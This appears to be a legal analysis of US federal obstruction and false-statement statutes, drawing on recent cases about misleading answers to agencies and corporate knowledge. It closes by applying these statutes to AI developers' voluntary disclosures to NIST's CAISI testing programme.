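In the first case, *United States v. Hernandez* (Gregory, 2026), the Fourth Circuit vacated Dennis Zeledon Hernandez's section 1505 conviction by two votes to one. An immigration court had ordered his removal from the country in 2019, and in 2023 he escaped from a detention centre ten days before Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to deport him. Judge Gregory reasoned that the immigration court's proceeding had ended with its order, and that ICE was merely carrying out that order, much as police officers execute a magistrate's warrant. ICE's power to issue subpoenas did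 not change this, because it was not using that power to establish facts or reach a decision.

Judge Wilkinson dissented. He thought the ordinary meaning of "proceeding" covered investigation, decision and enforcement as one continuous sequence, and he accused the majority of departing from other appeals courts.

Hannah Dugan, a state judge in Milwaukee, relied on *Hernandez* after her conviction. In April 2025, federal agents came to her courthouse to arrest a man ICE believed was in the country illegally. She told them they needed a judge's warrant, sent them to the chief judge's office, and directed the man and his lawyer out through a door normally reserved for jurors and staff. Agents caught him outside. The jury acquitted Dugan of concealing him but convicted her under section 1505.

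In June 2026, Adelman refused to reconsider the verdict. ICE had not yet reinstated the man's earlier removal order, so the arrest was a step in the agency's own investigation. Adelman also doubted that *Hernandez* was right to exclude enforcement. In *United States v. Senffner* (2002), the Seventh Circuit held that a Securities and Exchange Commission proceeding continued until the agency recovered misused funds. In July, Adelman fined Dugan $5,000 and did not send her to prison, according to ABC News' *Former Wisconsin judge avoids prison time after being convicted* (2026).

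Suppose a regulator investigates a defect, orders a recall, and then asks the manufacturer how many products it has repaired. If the manufacturer lies, prosecutors in the Seventh Circuit could argue that the proceeding lasts until the manufacturer has complied. Prosecutors in the Fourth Circuit could still bring the case, because the court in Gregory distinguished enforcement that grows out of the same agency's investigation. For most regulated companies, the disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks.

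### What "corruptly" means

Congress had to clarify this element after prosecutors lost part of their case against John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser. He was a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him on five counts, two of them under section 1505 for conduct that included lying to Congress.

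In *United States v. Poindexter* (1991), the D.C. Circuit reversed all five of Poindexter's convictions because prosecutors had not shown that they had avoided using testimony the government had compelled him to give. Judge Ginsburg gave a separate reason for reversing the two obstruction convictions. He wrote that the word "corruptly" was too vague to give people fair notice that section 1505 covered lying to Congress. It could mean corrupting someone else, for instance by persuading a witness to lie, or acting corruptly oneself.

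In 1996, Congress added a definition of "corruptly" for section 1505. Section 1515(b), quoted in the Department of Justice's *1727. Protection of Government Processes*, defines it as "acting with an improper purpose, personally or by influencing another". The definition expressly includes making a false or misleading statement, and withholding, concealing, altering or destroying a document or other information. By including "personally", Congress made clear that a person can obstruct a proceeding without corrupting anyone else.

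Prosecutors must still prove the improper purpose. A company that withholds a document because its lawyers honestly consider it privileged has not acted corruptly. In Dugan's case, Adelman discussed decisions under other obstruction statutes that require consciousness of wrongdoing, and told the jurors that they could convict her only if she meant to impede the proceeding "wrongfully". But he refused to exclude evidence of acts that were within her powers as a judge. An otherwise lawful act can be corrupt if done for a corrupt purpose.

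### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

The best corporate example is the conviction of Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the ride-hailing company's data security. In 2014, a hacker had found a login key in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and used it to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers from Uber's cloud storage.

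Sullivan became closely involved in Uber's response to the FTC. He gave its staff a presentation on the company's security, testified about encryption, and supervised the preparation of at least two official statements to the agency.

In October 2016, hackers found more keys in Uber's private GitHub account and used them to break into the same storage. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, they stole the details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the attack as research under Uber's "bug bounty" program, which rewarded outsiders for reporting security flaws, and omitted that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000.

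Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored private data was encrypted, even though the breach had shown that some of it was not. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the attack but falsely said the hackers had not downloaded any data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan, and disclosed the breach. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with more reporting obligations.

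In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction under section 1505 and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing someone else's serious crime. Prosecutors had dropped three wire-fraud charges before trial. Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years of probation in 2023 but warned that the defendant in the next such case would go to prison, even one with "the character of Pope Francis", according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026).

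Besides staying silent, Sullivan approved false statements to the FTC and helped disguise the breach as legitimate research, and both were strong evidence of an improper purpose. His conviction is therefore weaker support for prosecuting someone who only fails to tell investigators about a new problem.

### The link between the concealment and the proceeding

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC investigation. This requirement comes from *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), in which the defendant had lied to FBI agents who might or might not have testified before a grand jury. The Supreme Court held that the lies were too remote from the grand jury proceeding to obstruct it, because an act must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding.

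The Ninth Circuit upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025, and issued an amended opinion that November when it refused to rehear the case. Judge McKeown reasoned that the standard instructions already implied a nexus, because the case involved only one proceeding, Sullivan knew about it, and the jury had to find that he had corruptly tried to obstruct it. The court also found the evidence sufficient, whether a nexus meant a natural and probable effect or a relationship "in time, causation, or logic".

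During the appeal, the Justice Department changed its position and accepted that section 1505 requires a nexus. It repeated the concession in its 2026 brief and said that courts might give juries more specific instructions in future cases. That should help a defendant who misled one office without expecting the information to affect another office's investigation, though it did not help Sullivan. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) of June 29 shows that the justices declined to hear his case, which left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

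Sullivan also argued that jurors could convict him for withholding information only if he had a legal duty to disclose it to the FTC, a question the courts have not settled. McKeown did not decide it, because any error in the instructions would have been harmless. Sullivan conceded that Uber had a duty to disclose, and a person who willfully causes a company to break such a duty can be guilty even if he does not personally have that duty. On this evidence, the jury could not have found that Sullivan corruptly withheld the information without also finding that he caused Uber to withhold it.

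The decision therefore leaves open whether withholding information violates section 1505 when neither the individual nor the company had to disclose it. Prosecutors can point out that section 1515(b) lists "withholding" without mentioning a duty to disclose. A defendant can answer that keeping quiet is not improper if no law requires disclosure, and that the concern about fair notice in *Safavian* applies here too. The defendant's argument seems stronger in a case of pure silence, but it would be weak if the company had also sent the agency a misleading statement.

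### How section 1512(c) differs after *Fischer*

Section 1512(c) covers some of the same conduct and carries a much longer maximum sentence. Its first paragraph, which prosecutors used against Volkswagen, covers tampering with records and other objects. The second applies to anyone who "otherwise" corruptly obstructs an official proceeding. Prosecutors had treated it as a general ban on obstruction and used it against people who entered the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

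The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which concerned one of those defendants. It held that the second paragraph must be read in light of the first, so prosecutors must prove that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding, such as records, objects, testimony and other information. Destroying documents is still covered, and creating false evidence can be, but merely disrupting the proceeding is not.

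| | Section 1505 | Section 1512(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Corruptly influencing, obstructing or impeding a proceeding | Corruptly impairing records, testimony or other things used in a proceeding |
| Where the proceeding takes place | Federal agencies and Congress | Federal agencies, Congress, federal courts and grand juries |
| Must it be pending? | Yes | No |
| Usual maximum prison term | 5 years | 20 years |

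A company that fabricates a test report for an agency investigation could violate both statutes. If its staff instead bribe an investigator to drop the matter, section 1505 fits better because they have not tampered with evidence.

Section 1512(c) also requires an "official proceeding", a term some courts read more narrowly than "proceeding" in section 1505. In *United States v. Guertin* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a section 1512(c) charge against a former diplomat accused of making false statements during a routine security-clearance renewal.

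Judges disagree about how much *Fischer* should affect the reading of section 1505. Gregory cited it in *Hernandez* as a reason not to read "proceeding" to cover nearly everything an agency does. Adelman gave it little weight in Dugan's case because *Fischer* interpreted a different statute. Adelman's view is more persuasive on the kind of conduct section 1505 covers, because the Supreme Court relied on the list of evidence-tampering acts that comes before "otherwise" in section 1512(c), and section 1505 has no such list.

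## Can an answer that is true but misleading be a crime?

Whether a true but misleading answer to an agency is a crime depends on the statute and partly on what the agency asked. In the leading decision, *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1014, which bans any "false statement" to lenders and certain federal bodies, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 also uses the word "false", along with two others, so the decision has raised doubts about whether that statute covers such statements.

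### Three loans and a disputed bill

Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, then another $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014, for a total of $219,000. The bank failed in 2017, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) became responsible for collecting its loans. In February 2018, a company working for the FDIC sent Thompson a bill for $269,120.58, which included interest.

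Thompson phoned the company and disputed the balance, saying he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from" and thought he had borrowed $110,000. The following week he told two FDIC contractors, according to their notes, that he had borrowed $110,000 for "home improvement". He had actually used that loan to buy into a law firm. He and the FDIC later settled the debt for $219,000.

A jury convicted Thompson on two counts under section 1014. He argued that he had told the truth about the $110,000, because he had borrowed that amount and had only left out the later loans. The trial judge and the Seventh Circuit saw no need to decide whether he was right, because the Seventh Circuit's earlier decisions treated a misleading statement as enough to convict. The Sixth Circuit had read the statute more narrowly.

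### Why "false" does not mean "misleading"

Chief Justice Roberts's main argument was that "false" means not true, and a misleading statement can be true, so some misleading statements are not false. The government's lawyer accepted this at oral argument. One example of a true but misleading statement was a doctor who tells a patient about having performed an operation 100 times but leaves out that only one person survived it.

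The government pointed out that "false" can also mean "deceitful", and that reference books had long listed "false" and "misleading" as synonyms. Roberts thought this showed only that the words overlap. A statement can be both false and misleading, but section 1014 then applies because it is false. The word "any" in "any false statement" did not help the government either, because, he wrote, a law about "any Ford owner" does not cover all car owners.

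Other statutes supported his reading. Several expressly cover "false or misleading" statements, including section 1515(b), which defines "corruptly" for section 1505. If "false" already included "misleading", Congress would have had no reason to add the second word. Congress created section 1014 in 1948 by combining 13 older provisions, none of which used "misleading", although many other laws of the period did.

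Roberts also relied on *Williams v. United States* (1982), in which the Court reversed the conviction of a man who had deposited bad checks. Prosecutors said he had falsely represented that he had the money, but the Court held that a check is not a factual assertion and so cannot be true or false. The dissent in *Williams* objected that the same reasoning would excuse material omissions. Roberts agreed that it would, unless the omission made the statement false.

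The government's main precedent was *Kay v. United States* (1938), in which the Court said that an earlier version of the law protected against "false and misleading representations." Roberts replied that *Kay* nearly always used "misleading" to describe the intent behind a false statement and did not treat misleading statements as a separate crime.

### How context can make an answer false

The ruling protects fewer people than it first seems. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked him, "did you borrow $269,000?" The Court agreed that "at least some context" matters but did not say how much.

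Justice Alito went further in a separate opinion. He imagined a mother who finds only crumbs on a plate that had held 12 cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. The girl did, but she answers, "I ate three." Her words are true taken alone, since she ate three cookies and then nine more, but in context she is falsely claiming to have eaten only three.

Alito saw no clear line between a statement that is false in context and one that is merely misleading. He therefore thought it would be wrong to tell jurors they must acquit if they find a statement misleading. He wrote only for himself, but his approach fits Thompson's concession. It would also cover many evasive answers to regulators. If an agency asks a manufacturer which tests its product failed, and the manufacturer names two of the five, its answer implies that the product failed no others.

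The Supreme Court left open whether Thompson's own statements were false. Its formal judgment in *Patrick D. Thompson v. United States* (2025) returned the case to the Seventh Circuit on April 22, 2025, to consider whether a reasonable jury could have found them false. Justice Jackson thought the appeals court had little to do but uphold the verdict, because the trial judge had told jurors to convict only if Thompson made the false statements charged. Judges did not introduce the idea that a misleading statement was enough until after the verdict.

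Jackson's view is persuasive, especially for the second count, because Thompson never argued that the "home improvement" remark was true. On the first count, he was disputing a bill for $269,120.58, which is close to answering the question in his concession. Howe reports in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges* that Thompson had already served four months in prison by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

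### Whether the ruling carries over to section 1001

Section 1001(a)(2) covers any materially "false, fictitious, or fraudulent" statement. The simplest argument for applying *Thompson* to section 1001 is that "false" should mean the same thing in both statutes. In *Thompson*, Roberts cited a section 1001 case, *Brogan*, to explain that "any" false statement means a false statement "of whatever kind".

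Defendants can also rely on an older decision about perjury, *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath about his company's bankruptcy when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court reversed his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true, and said the questioner was responsible for noticing an evasive answer and asking again.

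Courts generally allow this literal-truth defence under section 1001 as well, according to a Justice Department manual discussed in the Federal Tax Crimes blog post *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (2025). In *United States v. Moses* (1996), for example, the Fifth Circuit said it could not uphold a section 1001 conviction based on a statement that was "true on its face." *Thompson* therefore strengthens an existing defence, though Jack Townsend, who writes the blog, expects the effect to be modest.

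The argument against extending the ruling depends mainly on the word "fraudulent". In *Thompson*, the Court refused to read "false" in a way that would make words in other statutes redundant. If a fraudulent statement must also be untrue, "fraudulent" adds little to "false".

*Bronston* itself leaves room for this argument. The Court said in a footnote that a different standard applies to criminally fraudulent statements, because the law goes quite far in punishing people who create a false impression by selecting true facts. A witness answers the questions a lawyer chooses, while someone committing fraud usually decides what to say and how to arrange it. A company drafting a letter to a regulator has much more control over what it says than Bronston had as a witness.

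Courts also read "fraudulent" broadly in mail and wire fraud cases. According to the law firm Benesch, nearly every federal appeals court has accepted, at least in some contexts, that omitting material information can be mail or wire fraud. They typically reason that "fraudulent pretenses" include omissions. The comparison is imperfect because those statutes punish a scheme to defraud, while section 1001(a)(2) punishes a statement.

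Both sides can use section 1001's separate concealment prong. Prosecutors can argue that it shows Congress plainly meant section 1001 to reach further than section 1014. Defendants can answer that Congress dealt with hidden facts in subsection (a)(1), and that prosecutors could avoid that subsection's stricter requirements if they could call the same half-truth a "fraudulent" statement under (a)(2).

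The defendants' answer seems stronger, particularly since courts already accept the literal-truth defence. But a company that relied on that defence would be taking a serious risk, because a jury might find its answer false in context.

### What courts have done since *Thompson*

The Seventh Circuit, whose reading the Supreme Court had rejected, addressed the decision in two later cases. Neither settles the question about section 1001(a)(2).

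In *United States v. Anthony Sabaini* (2025), the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of a Homeland Security agent who stole cash from drug dealers and took money from an informant in return for protection. He had left information about the informant's unauthorized drug deal off his agency's forms, and a jury convicted him of concealment, among other crimes. The court said in a footnote that *Thompson* was not relevant, because subsection (a)(1) covers concealing a material fact as well as making false statements. Prosecutors can therefore still use the concealment prong against a misleading omission if they can prove its other elements.

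The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Anne Pramaggiore and Michael F. McClain* (2026) concerned the former chief executive of Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois electricity company, and one of its lobbyists. A jury had convicted them of falsifying company records to hide payments to associates of a powerful state politician. The defendants argued that, after *Thompson*, "falsify" could not cover documents that were merely misleading or incomplete.

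The court did not decide whether they were right about the word. The jury instructions had required falsified records, and the court found more than enough evidence of them. For example, prosecutors had pointed to a contract amendment that added $5,000 for a contractor's "expanded role", although the contractor did no work. A misleading document often contains at least one false sentence like this, and *Thompson* then does little to help the defendant.

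The court still threw out the convictions, for a reason that matters to section 371. Prosecutors had charged a conspiracy with four aims, and the jurors did not specify in their verdict which aim they had accepted. A later Supreme Court decision on bribery made two of the aims invalid as the judge had explained them.

The same problem could arise if prosecutors charged a company with conspiring both to defraud an agency and to violate section 1001 by giving it true but misleading answers. If a court later ruled that true statements cannot violate section 1001, the company might get a new trial even though the defraud theory was sound. The risk varies by circuit, and the Third Circuit can uphold such a conviction if the evidence for the valid theory is overwhelming.

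*Thompson* may matter more for statutes that mention only "false" statements. Quinn Emanuel's *Misleading But Not False* (2025), a law firm's review of the decision, cites passport and naturalization laws as examples. It distinguishes them from laws against "false or fraudulent" statements, which section 1001(a)(2) more closely resembles.

### How the statutes compare

| Provision | Key words | Does it cover a misleading but true answer? | What else must prosecutors prove? |
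|---|---|---|---|
| Section 371, defraud clause | "Defraud", which courts read to include obstructing an agency by deceit, trickery or dishonest means | Yes, if the answer is part of a plan to deceive | An agreement, intent to obstruct a lawful function, and an overt act |
| Section 1001(a)(1) | "Conceals, or covers up by any trick, scheme, or device" | Sometimes, if the answer helps hide a fact | Materiality, knowing and willful conduct, and generally a duty to disclose |
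| Section 1001(a)(2) | "False, fictitious, or fraudulent" | Doubtful, unless the answer is false in context | Materiality, and knowing and willful conduct |
| Section 1505 | "Corruptly", which Congress defined to include making a "false or misleading statement" | Yes | A pending proceeding that the defendant knew about, and an improper purpose |

*Thompson* does little to weaken section 371, because the defraud clause does not depend on the word "false". The Justice Department could therefore include half-truths in its case against Boeing without proving that each one was false. Section 1505 covers such statements even more clearly, because Congress used the word "misleading", which Roberts found missing from section 1014.

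The statutes still leave a gap. Suppose an employee, acting alone, gives an agency a carefully worded answer that is true even in context. If no proceeding is pending and no rule or agreement requires the employee to say more, the answer may not violate any of these provisions. But if two employees draft the same answer together to obstruct the agency's work, prosecutors could charge them under section 371.

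### Ambiguous questions

An unclear question can defeat a false-statement case, because jurors have to know what an answer meant before they can find it false. If a question is so vague that people of ordinary intelligence could not agree on its meaning, courts call it fundamentally ambiguous and do not allow a conviction based on the answer. If the question merely has more than one reasonable meaning, the jury usually decides how the speaker understood it.

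The literal-truth defence is similarly narrow. Federal Tax Crimes cites *United States v. Sarwari* (2012), in which the Fourth Circuit limited the defence to statements that were "undisputedly literally true". If a company's answer was true on one reading but false on another reasonable one, the defence therefore doesn't end the case, and a jury may decide that the company meant the false one.

Suppose a battery overheats in five tests and then passes its final one. When a regulator asks, "Is the battery safe?", the manufacturer says yes, relying on the final test. Prosecutors would have trouble proving the answer false, because "safe" could mean that the final design met the required standard or that the battery had never overheated.

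The regulator could instead ask for a list of every test since January in which the battery exceeded 60 degrees Celsius. If the manufacturer lists only three of the five, the answer is false even if each entry is accurate, because the list is presented as complete. Specific requests also helped prosecutors prove materiality in *Moore* and a duty to disclose in *Bowser*.

An agency can also follow up on an evasive answer, as the lawyer questioning Bronston could have done by asking whether he had ever had a personal account. The agency does not need a subpoena to ask a company to confirm in writing that it has left nothing out. If the company knows of two more tests and still confirms that its list is complete, it has made a plainly false statement, and *Thompson* is not a defense.

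## What must a speaker, or a company, know for a misleading answer to be a crime?

A company that tells an agency its list of tests is complete when two are missing commits no crime if everyone involved believed the list was complete. Each statute requires a guilty state of mind. Section 371 requires an intent to obstruct by deceit, and section 1505 requires an improper purpose, which makes the act "corrupt".

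Section 1001 requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully". "Knowingly" means that the speaker must know the statement is untrue. An engineer who copies a wrong figure from a spreadsheet, believing it is right, has not acted knowingly. Courts disagreed for years about what "willfully" adds.

### Knowing that the lie is unlawful

Before 2014, the Third Circuit required prosecutors to prove that the speaker knew, in a general way, that making the false statement was unlawful. Six other appeals courts required proof only that the speaker deliberately said something they knew was false. The Justice Department had argued for that easier standard, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2014).

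In a March 2014 brief, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that it had changed its position and now accepted that "willfully" requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The concession covered both section 1001 and section 1035, a nearly identical statute on health care, and it matches the general rule for willful crimes in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). The Ninth Circuit then reversed the conviction in *United States v. Kelechi Ajoku*, one of the section 1035 cases that prompted the concession, and ordered a new trial because the jury instruction had not followed *Bryan*.

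Courts have since applied the stricter standard to section 1001. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, requires the defendant to know "both that the statement was untrue and that his or her conduct was unlawful." In *United States of America v. Victor Manuel Solis* (2016), the Fifth Circuit treated the older phrase "bad purpose" as stating the same requirement. But the Supreme Court has never defined "willfully" for section 1001 on this point, as the commentary to the Sixth Circuit's *False Statements to the United States Government* notes. The Justice Department could therefore try to withdraw its concession, though it would have to overcome the appeals courts' own rulings.

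The requirement is easier for prosecutors to meet than it sounds. Under the Sixth Circuit instruction, they need not prove that the defendant knew which law the statement broke. They also need not prove that the defendant was hiding anything illegal. John Lee, an immigration officer, told Homeland Security investigators that he had not funded his wife's massage parlor, though he had given her at least $30,000 for it. He argued that he had to know the funding itself was unlawful. The Department of Justice replied in 2019 that he only had to know that lying about it was unlawful. Its evidence that he knew this included his law degree, his years as a federal employee, and a form he had signed warning that investigators could use his answers against him.

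Regulatory staff at a large company would struggle to claim they thought lying to an agency was legal, especially if they signed a form that cited section 1001. The defence is more plausible for a junior engineer who exaggerates a result on an informal call and considers it salesmanship.

The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits have said that the speaker must also intend to deceive, but most other circuits disagree. The difference rarely matters, because someone who knowingly tells an unlawful lie nearly always wants the listener to believe it. It may have mattered in the case of John Natale, a surgeon whose reports described more complicated operations than he had performed. A jury acquitted him of fraud but convicted him of false statements under section 1035. The appeals court suggested that the jurors may have doubted his intent to deceive, although the Department of Justice found that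 explanation hard to reconcile with the verdict.

### Knowing that the matter is federal

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Yermian* (1984) that a speaker can violate section 1001 without knowing that the statement concerns a federal matter. Esmail Yermian had filled in a security questionnaire for his employer, a defence contractor. He left out a conviction for mail fraud and listed two companies that had never employed him. He admitted knowing that these answers were false but said he had not realized that they would go to a federal agency, although the form had "Defense Department" in its heading.

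The Court ruled against him five to four. It held that "knowingly and willfully" describes how a person makes the false statement, while the words about federal jurisdiction only explain why the statement is a federal concern. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, warned that the statute might now cover a lie told privately to a neighbour who then used it in work for a federal agency.

The majority did not decide whether the speaker must at least have been able to foresee the federal connection, because the jury had already found that Yermian knew or should have known of it. The Ninth Circuit now says that section 1001 requires no mental state about the federal connection.

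Suppose a manufacturer's employee gives a false test result to a private laboratory, which passes it to a federal agency. Under *Yermian*, the employee's ignorance of the agency is no defence. But since 2014 prosecutors have also had to prove that the employee knew the lie was unlawful, which is harder if the employee thought the result was a private matter between two businesses. This requirement may therefore protect some of the people Rehnquist worried about.

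Not knowing about the federal connection is a better defence under sections 371 and 1505, because both require an intent to obstruct federal business.

### Opinions and forecasts

Companies often give regulators judgments as well as facts. Under the Sixth Circuit instruction, a statement is false only if it was untrue when made and the speaker knew that at the time. For an opinion or a forecast, prosecutors therefore have to look at what the speaker believed then. A company that says "we believe the risk is low" has not lied just because the product later fails.

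A statement of belief is false if the speaker does not hold the belief. If a chief engineer emails a colleague that the batteries will probably catch fire, and the same day tells an agency that she believes the risk is low, she has lied about her opinion. An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact, as in "we believe the risk is low because every battery passed", when the speaker knows that one failed.

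*Omnicare* (2015) was a securities case about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It added that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion, such as that its own lawyers had advised the opposite.

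*Omnicare* applies only by analogy. It was a civil suit under a statute that expressly covers omissions that make a statement misleading, and the investors did not have to prove intent to deceive. Section 1001(a)(2) has no such wording, and after *Thompson* a court would probably be reluctant to add it. *Omnicare*'s reasoning about insincere opinions and false statements of fact applies well to § 1001(a)(2), because in both cases the speaker has said something untrue. Its reasoning about omissions applies only if the opinion itself implies something false.

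*United States v. Brown* (1998), which the Sixth Circuit commentary discusses, offers some support for convicting on that basis. The court upheld a section 1001 conviction based on an implied falsehood, reasoning that a person who uses an official document also asserts the facts that the rules governing the document necessarily imply. No such rules govern an opinion in an ordinary letter, so a jury would have to decide what the agency was entitled to infer from it.

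The same instruction defines a "fraudulent" statement as untrue, which is evidence against the argument that "fraudulent" extends section 1001(a)(2) to misleading but true answers.

An agency can make opinions easier to check by asking for numbers. If a company puts the risk at one failure in a million instead of calling it "low", prosecutors can compare that figure with the one its engineers used internally.

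### When one team knows and another speaks

Suppose a company's laboratory records a failed battery test. The company's regulatory team, unaware of the failure, later writes to an agency that the battery passed every test. The laboratory staff do not know about the letter. The statement is false, but no employee who helped make it knew that. A company's guilt normally depends on an employee's, so prosecutors would have to argue that the company knew everything its employees collectively knew.

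Their best precedent is the First Circuit's decision in *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987). Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that from a single teller by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until after it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers. An individual's acquittal, such as Forkner's in the Boeing case, therefore does not automatically clear the company.

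The First Circuit upheld the bank's convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* According to LexPlug's summary of the case, a company can willfully violate its reporting duty through its employees' collective knowledge or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations.

That reasoning suits a failure to report better than a false statement. The law required the bank itself to file the reports, and the bank could break that duty without anyone lying. Combining what the laboratory and the regulatory team knew would show that the company had the correct information in June, but not that anyone had decided to deceive the agency.

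The D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge in a civil case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which had promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million (D.C. Circuit, 2010). The trial judge had told jurors that they could judge what SAIC knew by the "collective knowledge" of its employees. The appeals court vacated the judgment, objecting that the instruction let the government prove its case by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" (Crowell & Moring, *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected*, 2010).

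That case arose under the False Claims Act, which defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees cannot meet that standard, they should not meet section 1001's stricter one. Prosecutors could answer that the D.C. Circuit was interpreting a different statute and that *Bank of New England* was a criminal case. Even so, the company in the battery example would probably have the better argument.

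The company might still face civil liability if it made the statement to get paid by the government. The law firm Venable describes a Fourth Circuit decision, *Savannah River*, about a contractor that had certified it had no conflicts of interest. The employee who submitted the certification knew of no conflict, but a colleague knew facts that made it false. The court held the contractor liable whether or not that colleague knew about the certification, and the penalties for 26 funding requests came to $195,000. Because that colleague knew all the relevant facts, the government did not need to combine what different employees knew. A criminal court would probably require more, since an employee who is unaware of a statement can hardly know that making it is unlawful.

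The criminal case becomes much stronger if someone in the laboratory knows about the letter. A person can violate section 1001 by willfully causing someone else to make a false statement. In *United States v. Emmons* (2021), a jury convicted the defendants of causing false submissions connected with a US Senate campaign. A laboratory manager who removes the failed test from a summary, knowing that the regulatory team will send it to the agency, could be guilty even if the team is innocent. The company could then be guilty through the manager, even without collective knowledge.

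### Deliberate ignorance

A person who deliberately avoids learning the truth can still be convicted under section 1001. The Congressional Research Service quotes a First Circuit decision that treats a speaker who "averted his eyes from the likely falsity" of a statement as knowing that it was false. The Sixth Circuit upheld a conviction because the defendant had deliberately ignored a high probability that a food stamp application contained a material falsehood.

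If the head of the regulatory team hears that the March tests went badly and tells the laboratory not to send her the results until the letter has gone out, a jury could find that she knew the letter was false. If she never thought to ask, she was careless, and carelessness is not enough. To maintain this distinction, the Fifth Circuit allows judges to instruct jurors on deliberate ignorance only when the defendant claims not to have known and the evidence suggests that the defendant deliberately avoided finding out.

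An agency can make such cases easier to prove by asking whoever signs an answer to certify that they checked with every team that ran tests. Someone who signs without checking has made a false statement about having checked, whatever the tests showed.

### Conspiracy within one company

Two employees of the same company can conspire to defraud the United States. In antitrust and some other civil cases, courts treat a company and its employees as a single actor that cannot conspire with itself, but they have generally refused to extend that rule to criminal conspiracy. Antitrust conspiracy law mainly targets separate businesses that stop competing. Criminal law punishes conspiracy because people who plan a crime together are more likely to carry it out, and working for the same employer does not reduce that danger.

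The case against Boeing depended on this rule, because the Department of Justice did not allege that anyone outside the company had conspired with its two technical pilots.

Prosecutors still have to prove that the employees agreed. If one employee knows about a failed test, another drafts the letter, and they never discuss it, adding their knowledge together does not amount to an agreement. In *Bank of New England*, prosecutors also charged the bank, McDonough and the two head tellers with conspiracy. The trial judge directed an acquittal on that count, but the jury later convicted the bank of failing to file the reports.

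## Are an AI developer's dealings with federal bodies covered when they are voluntary?

No federal law requires an AI developer to let the government test a model before releasing it. Officials therefore learn much of what they know about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, from companies that chose to tell them. Providing information voluntarily does not excuse lying. Section 1001 applied to Rodgers, who volunteered false stories to the FBI, and to Bowser, who misled an ethics inquiry he could have ignored.

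Coverage depends more on which body receives the answer than on whether the developer gave it voluntarily. Section 1001 requires that the matter be within that body's jurisdiction and that the answer be capable of influencing a decision. Section 371 requires a lawful government function that a conspiracy could impair, and section 1505 requires a pending proceeding. No court has ruled on any of these points for AI testing, so the conclusions here are inferred from decisions about other agencies.

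### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the models can do.

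The announcement describes the agreements' purpose but not their terms. CAISI has renegotiated the two older ones, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said they "reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, often records intentions rather than enforceable promises. The original agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell from these descriptions whether developers promised to give accurate or complete information.

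The missing terms matter most for the concealment prong. A term listing test results that a developer must hand over might create a duty to disclose them, but a general promise to cooperate probably would not.

Jurisdiction is much easier to establish. Under *Rodgers*, an agency needs only the authority to do the work in question. Congress has not written CAISI's role into law, but it has authorized NIST to do research on measuring AI systems. The Secretary of Commerce has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. A question about a model that CAISI is testing is not peripheral to its business.

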